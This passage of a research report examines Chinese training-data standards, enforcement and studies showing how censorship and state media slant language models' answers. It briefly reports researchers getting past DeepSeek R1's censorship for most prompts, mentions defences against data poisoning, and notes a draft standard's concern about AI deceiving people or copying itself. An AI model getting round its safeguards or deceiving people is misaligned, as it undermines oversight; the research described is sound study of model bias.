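| Information blocked under cybersecurity laws | Banned from training | Banned, including information blocked under regulations and "policy documents" | No such clause |
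| Foreign data | Must be reasonably matched with domestic data | Must be matched, "if it is necessary" to use it | Same |
| Filtering | Remove all illegal and unhealthy information | Same | Put all data through a filter to remove such information |
| Other companies' base models | No unfiled models | Only filed models | No such clause |
| Status of the risk list | Normative | Normative | For reference |
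| Final check of the data | 4,000 items by hand and 10 percent by software, from the whole collection | Same | Same amounts for each type of data |

The most revealing change is the removal of the clause on blocked information. The 2023 draft cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities order the blocking of foreign material. Read literally, the clause would have barred developers from training on anything blocked by the Great Firewall, including Wikipedia, even though most of its articles are harmless. TC260-003 widened the clause, but SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, released in May 2024, omitted it. Under the final text, a developer could include a blocked website if it passed the 5 percent test and no other law prevented this.

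The drafters may have decided that Chinese models needed foreign text to compete. They may also have thought the clause unworkable, because the government publishes no full list of the sites it blocks, though a developer in Beijing can check a particular site by trying to open it. Either way, they dropped the simplest political test of a source and kept one based on its content.

The clause on base models had a similar effect, because a company that adapts a foreign model inherits the original developer's choice of training data. Bit Wise reports that some people thought the wording in TC260-003 banned foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers believed a company could still get approval after enough further training. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause, and the final standard did not restore it. A Chinese service can therefore start from a model whose pre-training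 data no Chinese censor has influenced, if the service meets the other requirements.

The change in the filtering clause resembles the shift from requiring outcomes to requiring measures that Sun and Zeng found in the Interim Measures. TC260-003 also advised companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself. The national standard dropped that advice too, so it focuses more narrowly on content.

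### The companion standard on training data

On the same day, SAMR issued a more detailed standard for training data, also effective 1 November 2025. The *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652-2025, repeats the 5 percent limit and the duty to filter all the data. It requires developers to record the web address of each page they use and what the filter did.

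It also explains how to filter. For text, a developer needs lists of sensitive words, a list of ambiguous terms and a classifier. The developer must also build separate tools for each language and check that translating a passage does not change whether it is acceptable. Otherwise an English account of June 1989 could get past a filter designed for Chinese.

A developer that uses foreign data must add a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data to the same training batch. The general standard includes this check only in its appendix, while GB/T 45652 makes it a requirement in the main text. In machine learning, a batch can be a small group of examples that the model processes together, but GB/T 45652 also uses the word for a body of data that a company labels and stores separately. Under either meaning, the rule would prevent a company from training a model first on foreign text alone and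 then adding Chinese material.

Another rule requires each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, and text in each language counts as a separate type. This is hard to apply if every website is a separate source, because a developer could then use at most 100 websites for all its English text. The rule makes more sense if "source" means a broad category such as websites, other organisations or users, and the standard's assessment method uses similar wording.

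After filtering, post-training data must contain no known safety risks, while the general standard tolerates a small remainder. This is feasible because post-training datasets are much smaller. GB/T 45652 also recommends checking prompts, labelled examples and other models' answers for conflicts with "human values" or ethics, and it requires developers to align models with data that conforms to those values. This part of the standard doesn't call them socialist values, but that may make little difference in practice because the same data must first be free of everything on the political list.

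If a company trains on another AI service's answers, it must record the provider, the version and the date. A Chinese company could absorb a lot of foreign information by training on an American chatbot's answers, and an inspector could see from these records that it had done so.

GB/T 45652 became stricter during drafting, while the general standard became looser in several respects. The April 2024 draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had no 5 percent limit on sources, no 1 percent minimum and no rule about mixing domestic and foreign data. It required developers to identify and record risky content and filter it "adequately". Between 2023 and 2025, regulators abandoned the blanket ban on blocked material but added more detailed duties for the material that companies do use, so the period as a whole was not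 a retreat from controlling data.

### Values as a condition for datasets

Both standards mainly describe what developers should remove from training data. Draft rules on humanlike AI, which the Cyberspace Administration published on 27 December 2025, also describe what the data should contain. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), companies would have to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and reflect "excellent" traditional Chinese culture in both pre-training and later training. They would also have to clean and label the data and protect it from tampering.

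A company can satisfy a ban by deleting documents, but it's less clear how it could show that a dataset of computer code or chemistry papers reflects socialist values. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* identified turning this clause into practical compliance steps as a major challenge. A company might add approved texts or buy a collection from a state publisher. If regulators enforced the clause seriously, training data would have to include the official account, not just exclude competing ones.

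The draft also contained a consumer protection that might have burdened companies more. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, companies could train on users' conversations only if those users opted in. Geopolitechs expected this to make such data almost impossible to obtain, although it is some of the most useful material for improving a model. The rules were mainly meant to address risks such as addiction and self-harm, so it would be misleading to treat them chiefly as censorship.

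The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes their data requirements in terms of transparency, reliability, diversity and security. This short news summary doesn't mention socialist values, but it could easily have omitted a clause, so the absence is only weak evidence that the regulator dropped them.

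Even if the clause survived, the rules cover only services for the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Internal use and research would probably fall outside them. The services covered must also comply with the training-data duties in the Interim Measures. But a company that uses one base model for both a companion app and a general assistant would find it expensive to pre-train two versions, so a strict rule for companions could affect the assistant too.

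### Why a recommended standard can bind

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are not legally required to follow. But filing is compulsory for covered services, and officials need some way to judge the security assessment that goes with it. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 can be used for filing, testing and evaluation.

TC260-003 had already called on companies to follow its assessment method when filing and to submit the report. If a company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report. A company could depart from a clause if it proved that its own method was equally effective. SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, an account by a European standards project in China, likewise describes an assessment against the Basic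 Requirements as mandatory when companies file.

A company that ignores the standard would therefore have to persuade officials some other way while its product waits for approval. Even following the standard may not be enough. Bit Wise notes that the authorities test models themselves before release. Provincial offices of the internet regulator often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. This gives companies a reason to exceed the published minimums.

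The need for approval also affects work that the Interim Measures exempt. If a laboratory later wants to offer a research model to the public, it will need records and checks made when the data was collected, and replacing the pre-training data would mean training the model again from the start. A company that expects to release its model therefore has good reason to follow the data rules before they apply.

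Officials are less able to verify compliance with the rules on training data than with the rules on models' answers. Bit Wise lists three documents that companies submit in addition to the assessment: their rules for annotators, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can read these and question the model, but the company tests the training data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data are difficult to enforce. In April 2024, an Alibaba article asked regulators to avoid excessive restrictions on training data and to place more restrictions on models' output.

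## Whether Chinese developers actually remove political material

No leading Chinese developer publishes its full training data, and the companies disclose little about safety in general. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety-test results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Secrecy about training data is not in itself a sign of censorship, since leading American developers also keep theirs private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because a list of sources would help copyright holders sue them.

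### What the regulator reports

The Cyberspace Administration has run two national campaigns against AI misuse, both of which covered training data. The first began on 30 April 2025 and was planned to last three months. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, its targets included companies that trained on information infringing other people's intellectual property or privacy. The regulator also objected to false content, data from unlawful sources and the lack of any system for managing training data. None of these is openly political, although officials could count embarrassing reports as false content.

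Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that by 20 June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, deleted over 960,000 pieces of information and acted against over 3,700 accounts. None of these totals measures how much text any company removed from a training set.

The second campaign began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), a report by the state news agency, lists the security of training datasets among the things officials would examine. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), published in July, gives the regulator's account of the first phase. Officials dealt with 14,000 AI products but took down only nine illegal open-source datasets, and they did not name the datasets or say what was wrong with them. In Zhejiang, the home province of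 Alibaba and DeepSeek, the regulator ordered companies to fix problems with the safety of their training data. DeepSeek had added software that checks for anomalies during data collection and cleaning, to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating a model. A developer in any country would want this defence against data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change what a model learns.

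The most direct official claim came in September. Citing the regulator, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that some of China's best-known chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had "tightened review of training and output content". This probably refers mainly to non-political content. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), a Chinese report on the same announcement, reports that regulators urged these companies to inspect themselves and get better at recognising and blocking content harmful to minors. The regulator's examples of offenders included AI characters with sexually explicit profiles and accounts impersonating public figures. A company could have responded to all of this by removing more pornography from its data.

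### What developers say

DeepSeek's technical report on V2, a model released in May 2024, is more informative than anything from the regulator. The company wrote that it had filtered "contentious content", including values influenced by regional cultures, out of its pre-training data to avoid unnecessary bias on controversial topics. It also reported that V2 did slightly worse than some rivals on a set of moral questions that the company associated with American values.

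At least one leading developer, DeepSeek, has said explicitly that it removed text from its pre-training data because of the text's viewpoint. The statement has two weaknesses as evidence of political censorship. DeepSeek didn't name any topics, and its word "contentious" could cover American arguments about abortion as easily as the status of Taiwan. DeepSeek also used the filter to explain a weak test result, so it had a reason to make the filter sound thorough.

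Other developers have been vaguer. In its 2024 report on its Yi models, the Beijing company 01.AI described a classifier that removed toxic web pages, such as those containing violence, pornography and "political propaganda". That last term could cover much of the *People's Daily*, though the company presumably didn't mean to exclude it. Baichuan, in its 2023 report on Baichuan 2, mentioned violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech, but not politics. Developers write these reports largely for other engineers, including foreign ones, and may prefer not to advertise political filtering, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't do it.

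In 2024 Alibaba asked for fewer limits on training data, but in the passage that Bit Wise quotes, it asked for openness only where the data did not cross the "red lines" of national security, personal information and trade secrets. Chinese officials interpret national security broadly enough to include much of what the Party forbids. Alibaba may therefore have been accepting limits on political material to gain more freedom with other kinds of text.

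Chinese industry analysts summarize the case for cleaning data as "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model will not produce what it never learned. Alibaba said in a February 2024 white paper that it applied controls at every stage from training data to deployment. But the company also argued that much of the risk came from users who deliberately provoke bad answers, and that controlling users was one of the most effective measures. A company that believes this is likely to put more effort into monitoring conversations than into cleaning training data.

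### Paperwork and enforcement

A company could probably skip removing political material for a while without being caught, because developers test their own data. They can hire an outside assessor instead, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost none had. Bit Wise also cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argued that companies might still train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators, though this is one person's view of what is possible and not a documented case.

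The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had similar doubts. Introducing *Cybersecurity Technology*, their English version of the final standard on generative AI services, they wrote that it was unclear how far officials could enforce its stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Competition probably makes companies reluctant to spend months building filters, or to lose the harmless history and news that a crude filter would also delete. It probably gives them little reason to keep the dissident essays themselves, which are a tiny part of the web.

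The penalties that companies fear most also depend on what users see. The China Media Project, a research group, reported in 2024 that iFlytek, a state-linked company, lost $1.6 billion in market value after people found that its Spark system had generated an article insulting Mao Zedong. A company in that position has to stop the next such article quickly, and cleaning the pre-training data would be far too slow.

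In December 2026, the police published better evidence of what developers actually do. Cyber units under the Ministry of Public Security had spent the year inspecting AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, reports that more than 60 percent of the companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer, which the police did not name, had relied entirely on suppliers to vet and train its outsourced labelling workers.

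The ministry's cyber bureau made a broader criticism in the notice itself, which the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 published as *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). It wrote that most operators still concentrated on getting models to say fewer wrong things and lacked verifiable control over their output and data. It said companies most often create a false appearance of compliance by buying security equipment they don't use and announcing rules they don't carry out.

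These findings are fairly credible because they embarrass the state as well as the companies, all of which had been through an official procedure meant to catch such problems. They are less informative about politics. The police did not reveal how many companies they inspected or how they chose them. By the end of October China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. Many of the registered applications are probably small products built on another company's model, and their makers may do little training of their own.

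The 60 percent figure also combines different kinds of failure. A company could delete every page about the Tiananmen killings and still fail because it kept no record of where the rest came from, while another with excellent records could fail because it removed almost nothing. The figure is a good reason to distrust compliance documents, but it doesn't measure how much political text stayed in the data.

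### What the models still know

A model's answers are harder to fake than a compliance report. *R1dacted* also examined how DeepSeek's R1 answers without the company's filter. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering. On the censored questions, it skipped this step and either refused or, far more often, gave a stock statement in favour of China. That looks like a trained response, because a model that lacked the information would more likely have reasoned as usual and then guessed.

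The researchers also got past the censorship for about 98 percent of the prompts they tried. This suggests that R1 had kept much of the information it would not state, although some of its answers could have been invented.

Versions of R1 that other groups have retrained on factual answers are weaker evidence that the original training data included political material, because they may have learned the facts from those answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues sometimes got correct answers from Chinese models as released, which retraining by other groups cannot explain. Those models may still not have learned the facts from web pages, since training on another company's chatbot answers can bring back what a developer had filtered out.

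A Chinese model's knowledge of Tiananmen shows that its developer did not remove all the text about it, but the developer may still have removed much of it. If a collection contains *N* documents about a subject and a filter removes a share *r* of them, *N*(1 − *r*) remain. Models recall a fact more reliably when more documents mention it, so the same filter can leave a model's knowledge of a famous event almost intact and erase its knowledge of an obscure one. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

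| Subject | Documents before filtering | Left if the filter catches 90 percent | Left if it catches 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-famous massacre | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Dissident known mainly to specialists | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Protest in one county | 50 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

With 2,000 documents left, a large model would probably still learn when and where the massacre happened, but it would learn little or nothing about the county protest. Test questions about the most famous forbidden subjects are therefore the least likely to detect removal.

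Gaps about less famous people fit this explanation, but they are hard to interpret. The China Media Project found that iFlytek's Spark explained in detail what the doctor Zhong Nanshan did during the SARS and Covid-19 outbreaks, but replied that it had no information when asked about Jiang Yanyong, who exposed the SARS cover-up and later criticised the 1989 crackdown. ChatGPT-3.5 answered both questions easily.

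The China Media Project counts this as a gap in Spark's knowledge. That may be right, but someone using the online service couldn't tell a gap from a trained or filtered reply. The false biography of Liu Xiaobo that Pan and Xu received is better evidence of missing knowledge.

A fairer test would use pre-trained models that the developer hasn't yet taught to refuse anything. Researchers could ask Chinese and foreign models about pairs of equally obscure facts, for example a strike and a flood that the same number of newspapers covered. If the Chinese models knew as much as the others about floods but much less about strikes, material about strikes had been removed, but it could have been removed by web censors rather than the developer. Choosing events reported mainly in English would help separate the two explanations, since Chinese censors can't delete those reports.

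### Adding approved text

A government can also outweigh unwanted text by supplying more of its own. People's Data, a subsidiary of the *People's Daily*, argued for this in February 2024. According to the China Media Project, it reported that only 1.3 percent of the roughly five billion pieces of data available for training language models were in Chinese, and warned that relying on Western data brought political risks. The newspaper's "mainstream values corpus" is one response. Other datasets consist of *People's Daily* articles or texts on Xi Jinping Thought, the leader's official doctrine. The Cyberspace Administration has introduced a language model based on the Xi Jinping Thought texts. Zhang Yongdong, chief scientist of a laboratory at the newspaper, compared training a model to raising a child, whose early environment determines the person it becomes.

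The *People's Daily* has an interest in this argument because its own data becomes more valuable as Western data appears more dangerous. Little is publicly known about the size of its corpora or whether any leading chatbot was trained on them.

In 2023, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released WanJuan, a dataset of more than two terabytes of text, images and video. The laboratory said it had aligned the content with mainstream Chinese values. It trained its own InternLM models on the dataset and is the only known user. Most of a dataset that size is ordinary material, so "mainstream values" may refer more to how the laboratory cleaned the data than to what it added.

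Baichuan is a clearer example of a developer adding material. For Baichuan 2, it collected several million pages on subjects such as policy, law and traditional virtues from hundreds of reputable websites that it considered to represent positive values. It then made training more likely to draw on those pages. This matters because approved text is otherwise a small part of any large collection.

Suppose a developer has ten trillion tokens of text, including 10 billion from an approved corpus on Chinese politics and 20 billion from other writing on the subject. If it trains a model on each approved document five times and everything else once, the approved corpus makes up only about 0.5 percent of the training text. But its share of the text about Chinese politics rises from a third to 71 percent. The developer could do this without deleting any foreign articles, and the model's general knowledge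 would hardly change.

Most government support for training data seems to have other aims. In 2026 Shanghai offered companies vouchers towards the cost of high-quality datasets, and the city commission that runs the scheme listed priority fields such as autonomous driving, finance and health care (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). In June 2026 China finalised a national plan to address a shortage of industrial data, particularly for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative* is a translation of the draft. China is spending money on data because its companies don't have enough data, and political corpora are probably a small part of that effort.

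### How much each explains

Comparing two versions of DeepSeek's R1 helps to separate the effects of pre-training data from those of later training. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, quoted by Global Voices, asked R1 to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The original version answered in detail but leaned subtly towards the official view. The May 2025 update said less and defended China's position much more emphatically. DeepSeek built both versions on the same pre-trained model, so the difference must have come from later training or chance variation between answers, not from deleting web pages or adding a state corpus before pre-training. This was only one question, but the result agrees with what *R1dacted* found about R1's drilled replies.

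Removing political material from pre-training data probably explains little of the censorship that users notice on famous subjects. It may explain more of the omissions they don't notice, such as when an answer leaves out a dissident or includes few critical arguments about Party history. Chinese developers do filter their data, and DeepSeek has described filtering by viewpoint, so they likely remove at least some political text.

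The evidence that developers deliberately add official material is weaker. Baichuan's report shows that at least one company favoured approved pages, but there is no good evidence that corpora from the *People's Daily* or the regulator had much effect on the leading models. State-written text is common on the open web, so a model could learn the official account even if nobody added it on purpose.

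Much of the apparent compliance is paperwork, though the police figures are too crude to show how much of it concerns politics. In their December notice, the police urged companies to keep records that trace data to its source and explain its use, and warned that inspectors may treat a company's failure to prove it followed a rule as evidence of bad management. If a company had to produce such records for every dataset, it would find it harder to hide forbidden sources and might decide it is easier to remove them.

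## How censored and state-written text reaches models without any order

A government that controls its country's media also changes the text that AI developers collect, including developers abroad. This influence requires no rule about AI and may not be deliberate. Developers find less criticism of the government because censors delete it or people are too frightened to write it. They also find a lot of official text, because governments publish it freely and other websites copy it.

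Censorship and state publishing both change the balance of what a model learns to predict. Suppose a collection has 100 documents that favour a leader and 100 that criticise the leader. A censor who deletes 90 of the critical ones makes the ratio ten to one in the leader's favour, and so does a state publisher who adds 900 favourable ones.

### Missing criticism and free official news

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts, shows how Baidu Baike excludes criticism. The site had no entry for the "June 4th Incident" or for well-known activists such as Chen Guangcheng. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message. For sensitive subjects such as political figures, the site's rules allowed only government outlets as sources.

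Censorship also reduces how much people write outside the country. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* cites research finding that when China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2005, even contributors who still had access lost part of their audience and wrote less.

Official text is plentiful because governments pay for it and give it away. Newspapers in democracies need income, so many charge readers, and some are suing AI companies for using their articles. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, for pages from state media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English-language pages they found, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters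 blocked the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets mostly did not.

The 93 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, partly because state media of all kinds supplied only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. The "controlled" category also isn't limited to authoritarian states, since it includes the American agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. The database behind the labels reclassified that agency in 2025. With the database's 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

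State media matter more in languages with little other text online. They supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. The Uyghur figure covers state media from every country, not just China. For Chinese, the figure was 0.2 percent, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, and official text also spreads through copying.

### Tracing state text into training data

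Waight and colleagues searched nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls, for copies of two sets of articles. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, which newspapers print on the central government's instructions. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

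To detect copying, the researchers counted every five-word sequence in each document. If the vectors **a** and **b** hold the counts for two documents, their similarity is **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖‖**b**‖). This is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. They set the threshold for a match at 0.2, because web pages also contain menus and advertisements. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

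About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3 percent to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded every known Chinese government and news site would still keep most of the copied text. The sites with the most matches included a fiction-reading site and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official articles, often because standard political phrases had spread across the Chinese internet.

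When the same researchers searched for copies of both kinds of text across the web, state-coordinated media was about 12 times as common in such a dataset as Chinese-language Wikipedia. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article in Good Authority, says state-produced news is 41 times as common. That overstates the difference because it compares copies of state news found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site.

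OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They found 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially distinctive of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the real one. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as many as from a comparison set of common phrases elsewhere in CulturaX.

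These rates are high enough to be good evidence of exposure, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training text. But many of the phrases are slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from almost any Party document. So the researchers also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from widely reprinted articles, and found that the models had memorised some of those too.

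### Training a model on more state text

A model can memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it. To test for that effect, Waight and colleagues gave extra pre-training to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. It had seen very little Chinese, so they could control most of what it learned in the language. They trained separate versions on up to 64,000 documents from one of three collections:

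- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- other Chinese documents from CulturaX, matched by length

The researchers then used the same English examples to teach every version to answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, 50 percent of the answers would be judged more favourable. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent were. The other two collections also made the model more favourable, but less so.

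The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful, because those articles covered similar events in newspapers the state also controlled. It suggests that the official wording itself had an effect, beyond the choice of subjects. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripts answered that China was a democracy.

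The effect carried over strongly to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and more weakly to questions in Korean. These languages share some written characters with mainland Chinese, so the model processes some of the same tokens. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

The experiment is good evidence that state text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how far such text has shifted ChatGPT's. Llama was trained on the new articles at the end of its pre-training, and models tend to be more influenced by recent training data. A commercial model's training data mixes such articles with trillions of other words. The 80 percent score also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. The researchers got similar evidence from a newer model, Llama 3.1, but couldn't reproduce a commercial company's training.

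### Asking the same question in two languages

The Llama results suggest a way to test commercial models from outside. A model relies more on the Chinese text in its training data when it answers in Chinese, so Chinese state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. Researchers can ask the same question in both languages and use the English answer as the baseline.

Waight and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and asked nine research assistants to choose the answer more favourable to China. They translated each pair into one language so that the raters couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese. The raters chose the Chinese answer 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

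The researchers also used AI models as judges, which let them test more systems:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 percent |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 percent |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 percent |

Using a sample of human ratings to correct for possible bias in the AI judge barely changed the results. The gap was larger for each company's more capable model, so general improvements in quality had not removed it.

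Researchers' questions may differ from what people normally ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 real messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. In the team's sample of political requests from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, half were for written work such as school essays, and only 30 percent sought information or opinions. Some of the slanted text will therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, under a student's or an employee's name.

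The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language, so its media are a likely source of the models' training text in that language. The team asked the models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in the local language and in English. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so.

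Most of these models have since been retired. Before publication, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese and English comparison and the cross-national study on newer ones. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89 for the newer models (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every model they tested still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese, and the newer models had memorised more of the official phrases.

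### Whether Chinese text is simply more favourable to China

People often write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, so a model might describe China more favourably in Chinese because most people who write in Chinese are Chinese, whatever their government does. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China. But the writers' nationality can't explain why scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese news on the same topics.

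The 37-country study is harder to explain by ordinary patriotism. If patriotism caused the gap, answers in Norwegian and Danish should also favour Norway and Denmark, and they don't. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, to check whether models were more positive in the languages of less free countries whatever the subject. They mostly found no such pattern, although answers in those languages did favour China somewhat. Countries with little press freedom also differ from countries like Norway in wealth, the amount of text online and other ways, and 37 countries are too few to rule out all of these as causes.

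A better test compares texts within the Chinese language, which Yang and Roberts had done before chatbots became popular. They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They took embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm on Baidu Baike and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, and measured how closely each associated political terms with favourable words. For a term *t*, the score was:

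*s*(*t*) = average cos(*t*, *a*) − average cos(*t*, *b*)

where each *a* is a positive word such as "stability", each *b* is a negative word such as "chaos", and the cosine measures how similar two words' lists are.

The Baidu Baike embeddings had less favourable associations for freedom (−0.62), democracy (−0.50) and collective action (−0.66), and more favourable ones for the Communist Party (1.05). These differences were medium to large by the usual standards. When the researchers used a general list of positive and negative words, the difference for freedom disappeared and the one for the Party grew.

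These associations affected software built on the embeddings. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings between programs. The programs were about equally accurate overall but made different political mistakes. One that used the Baidu Baike embeddings gave a negative label to a headline saying that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

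Dissidents were an exception, because the Baidu Baike embeddings did not consistently associate them with negative words. The encyclopaedia probably mentioned them too rarely for the software to learn much about them. For 12 of 18 people the Party had denounced, Wikipedia had more pages linking to them than Baidu Baike did, although it was then a sixteenth of the size. Missing text may therefore leave a model with little information about the Party's critics rather than a bias against them.

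*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) applied the same idea to seven American chatbot models. Mainland China mostly uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones, so the researchers could ask the same question in the same words and change only the characters. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority when asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, but described mass detention and government oppression when asked in traditional ones.

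They asked about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored terms and political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. To compare the answers, they built a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text. They trained it on Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia, then tested it on news from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, where it was 91 percent accurate.

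When asked in Chinese, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 gave more answers resembling censored text in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Llama's answers also differed between the two scripts for the ordinary nouns, so censorship may not explain its result. By contrast, a substantial share of the answers from Anthropic's two Claude models resembled censored text in traditional characters, but almost none did in simplified.

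Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that all seven models showed censorship bias seems too strong. They ran several tests on each model without correcting for how many they ran. They also treated a difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence, even though the models refused more often in traditional characters overall. The classifier results for GPT-4o and the Gemini models are more convincing.

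The comparisons within Chinese make it unlikely that the language itself explains the difference, but they can't separate censorship from sincere opinion. Many people in Taiwan have their own reasons to dislike Beijing, and many people on the mainland are genuinely patriotic. Their patriotism is partly a result of what the state teaches and permits, so no website can show what people there would have written without censorship.

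Developers' post-training might also differ between languages. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google's chatbot followed Russian information controls more closely when asked in Russian. Comparing answers alone can't show whether a difference comes from that kind of safeguard or from the training text.

### Why the evidence works only in combination

Each piece of evidence has a gap on its own. CulturaX is public, but commercial developers may use different data or clean it differently. Memorised phrases show that a model was trained on official text, but not that this changed the views it expresses. The Llama experiment established cause and effect, but only in a small model. The language comparisons found the expected pattern in large models but did not establish its cause. The cross-national study found only a correlation.

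Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. That seems right, because each alternative explains only some of the results. The size of the effect is much less certain. A direct test would require training two large models from scratch, one without any text that state control had affected. This would be extremely expensive, and nobody could identify all the text to leave out.

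The researchers think they undercounted state influence, since they searched for only two kinds of official text and could not measure self-censorship. They also warn that future models may respond differently. A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before answering, but any influence on the English answers would remain.

### Influence without a rule

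Regimes can influence chatbots indirectly without having power over the companies that build them, although the argument that they will bend AI to their interests assumes they have that power. This indirect influence affects ChatGPT and Claude, even though Beijing does not regulate their developers and blocks ChatGPT in China. Chinese speakers abroad are probably the people most exposed to the resulting answers. Ahmed and colleagues point out that some of them left China to escape political control and might now encounter its effects through an American chatbot.

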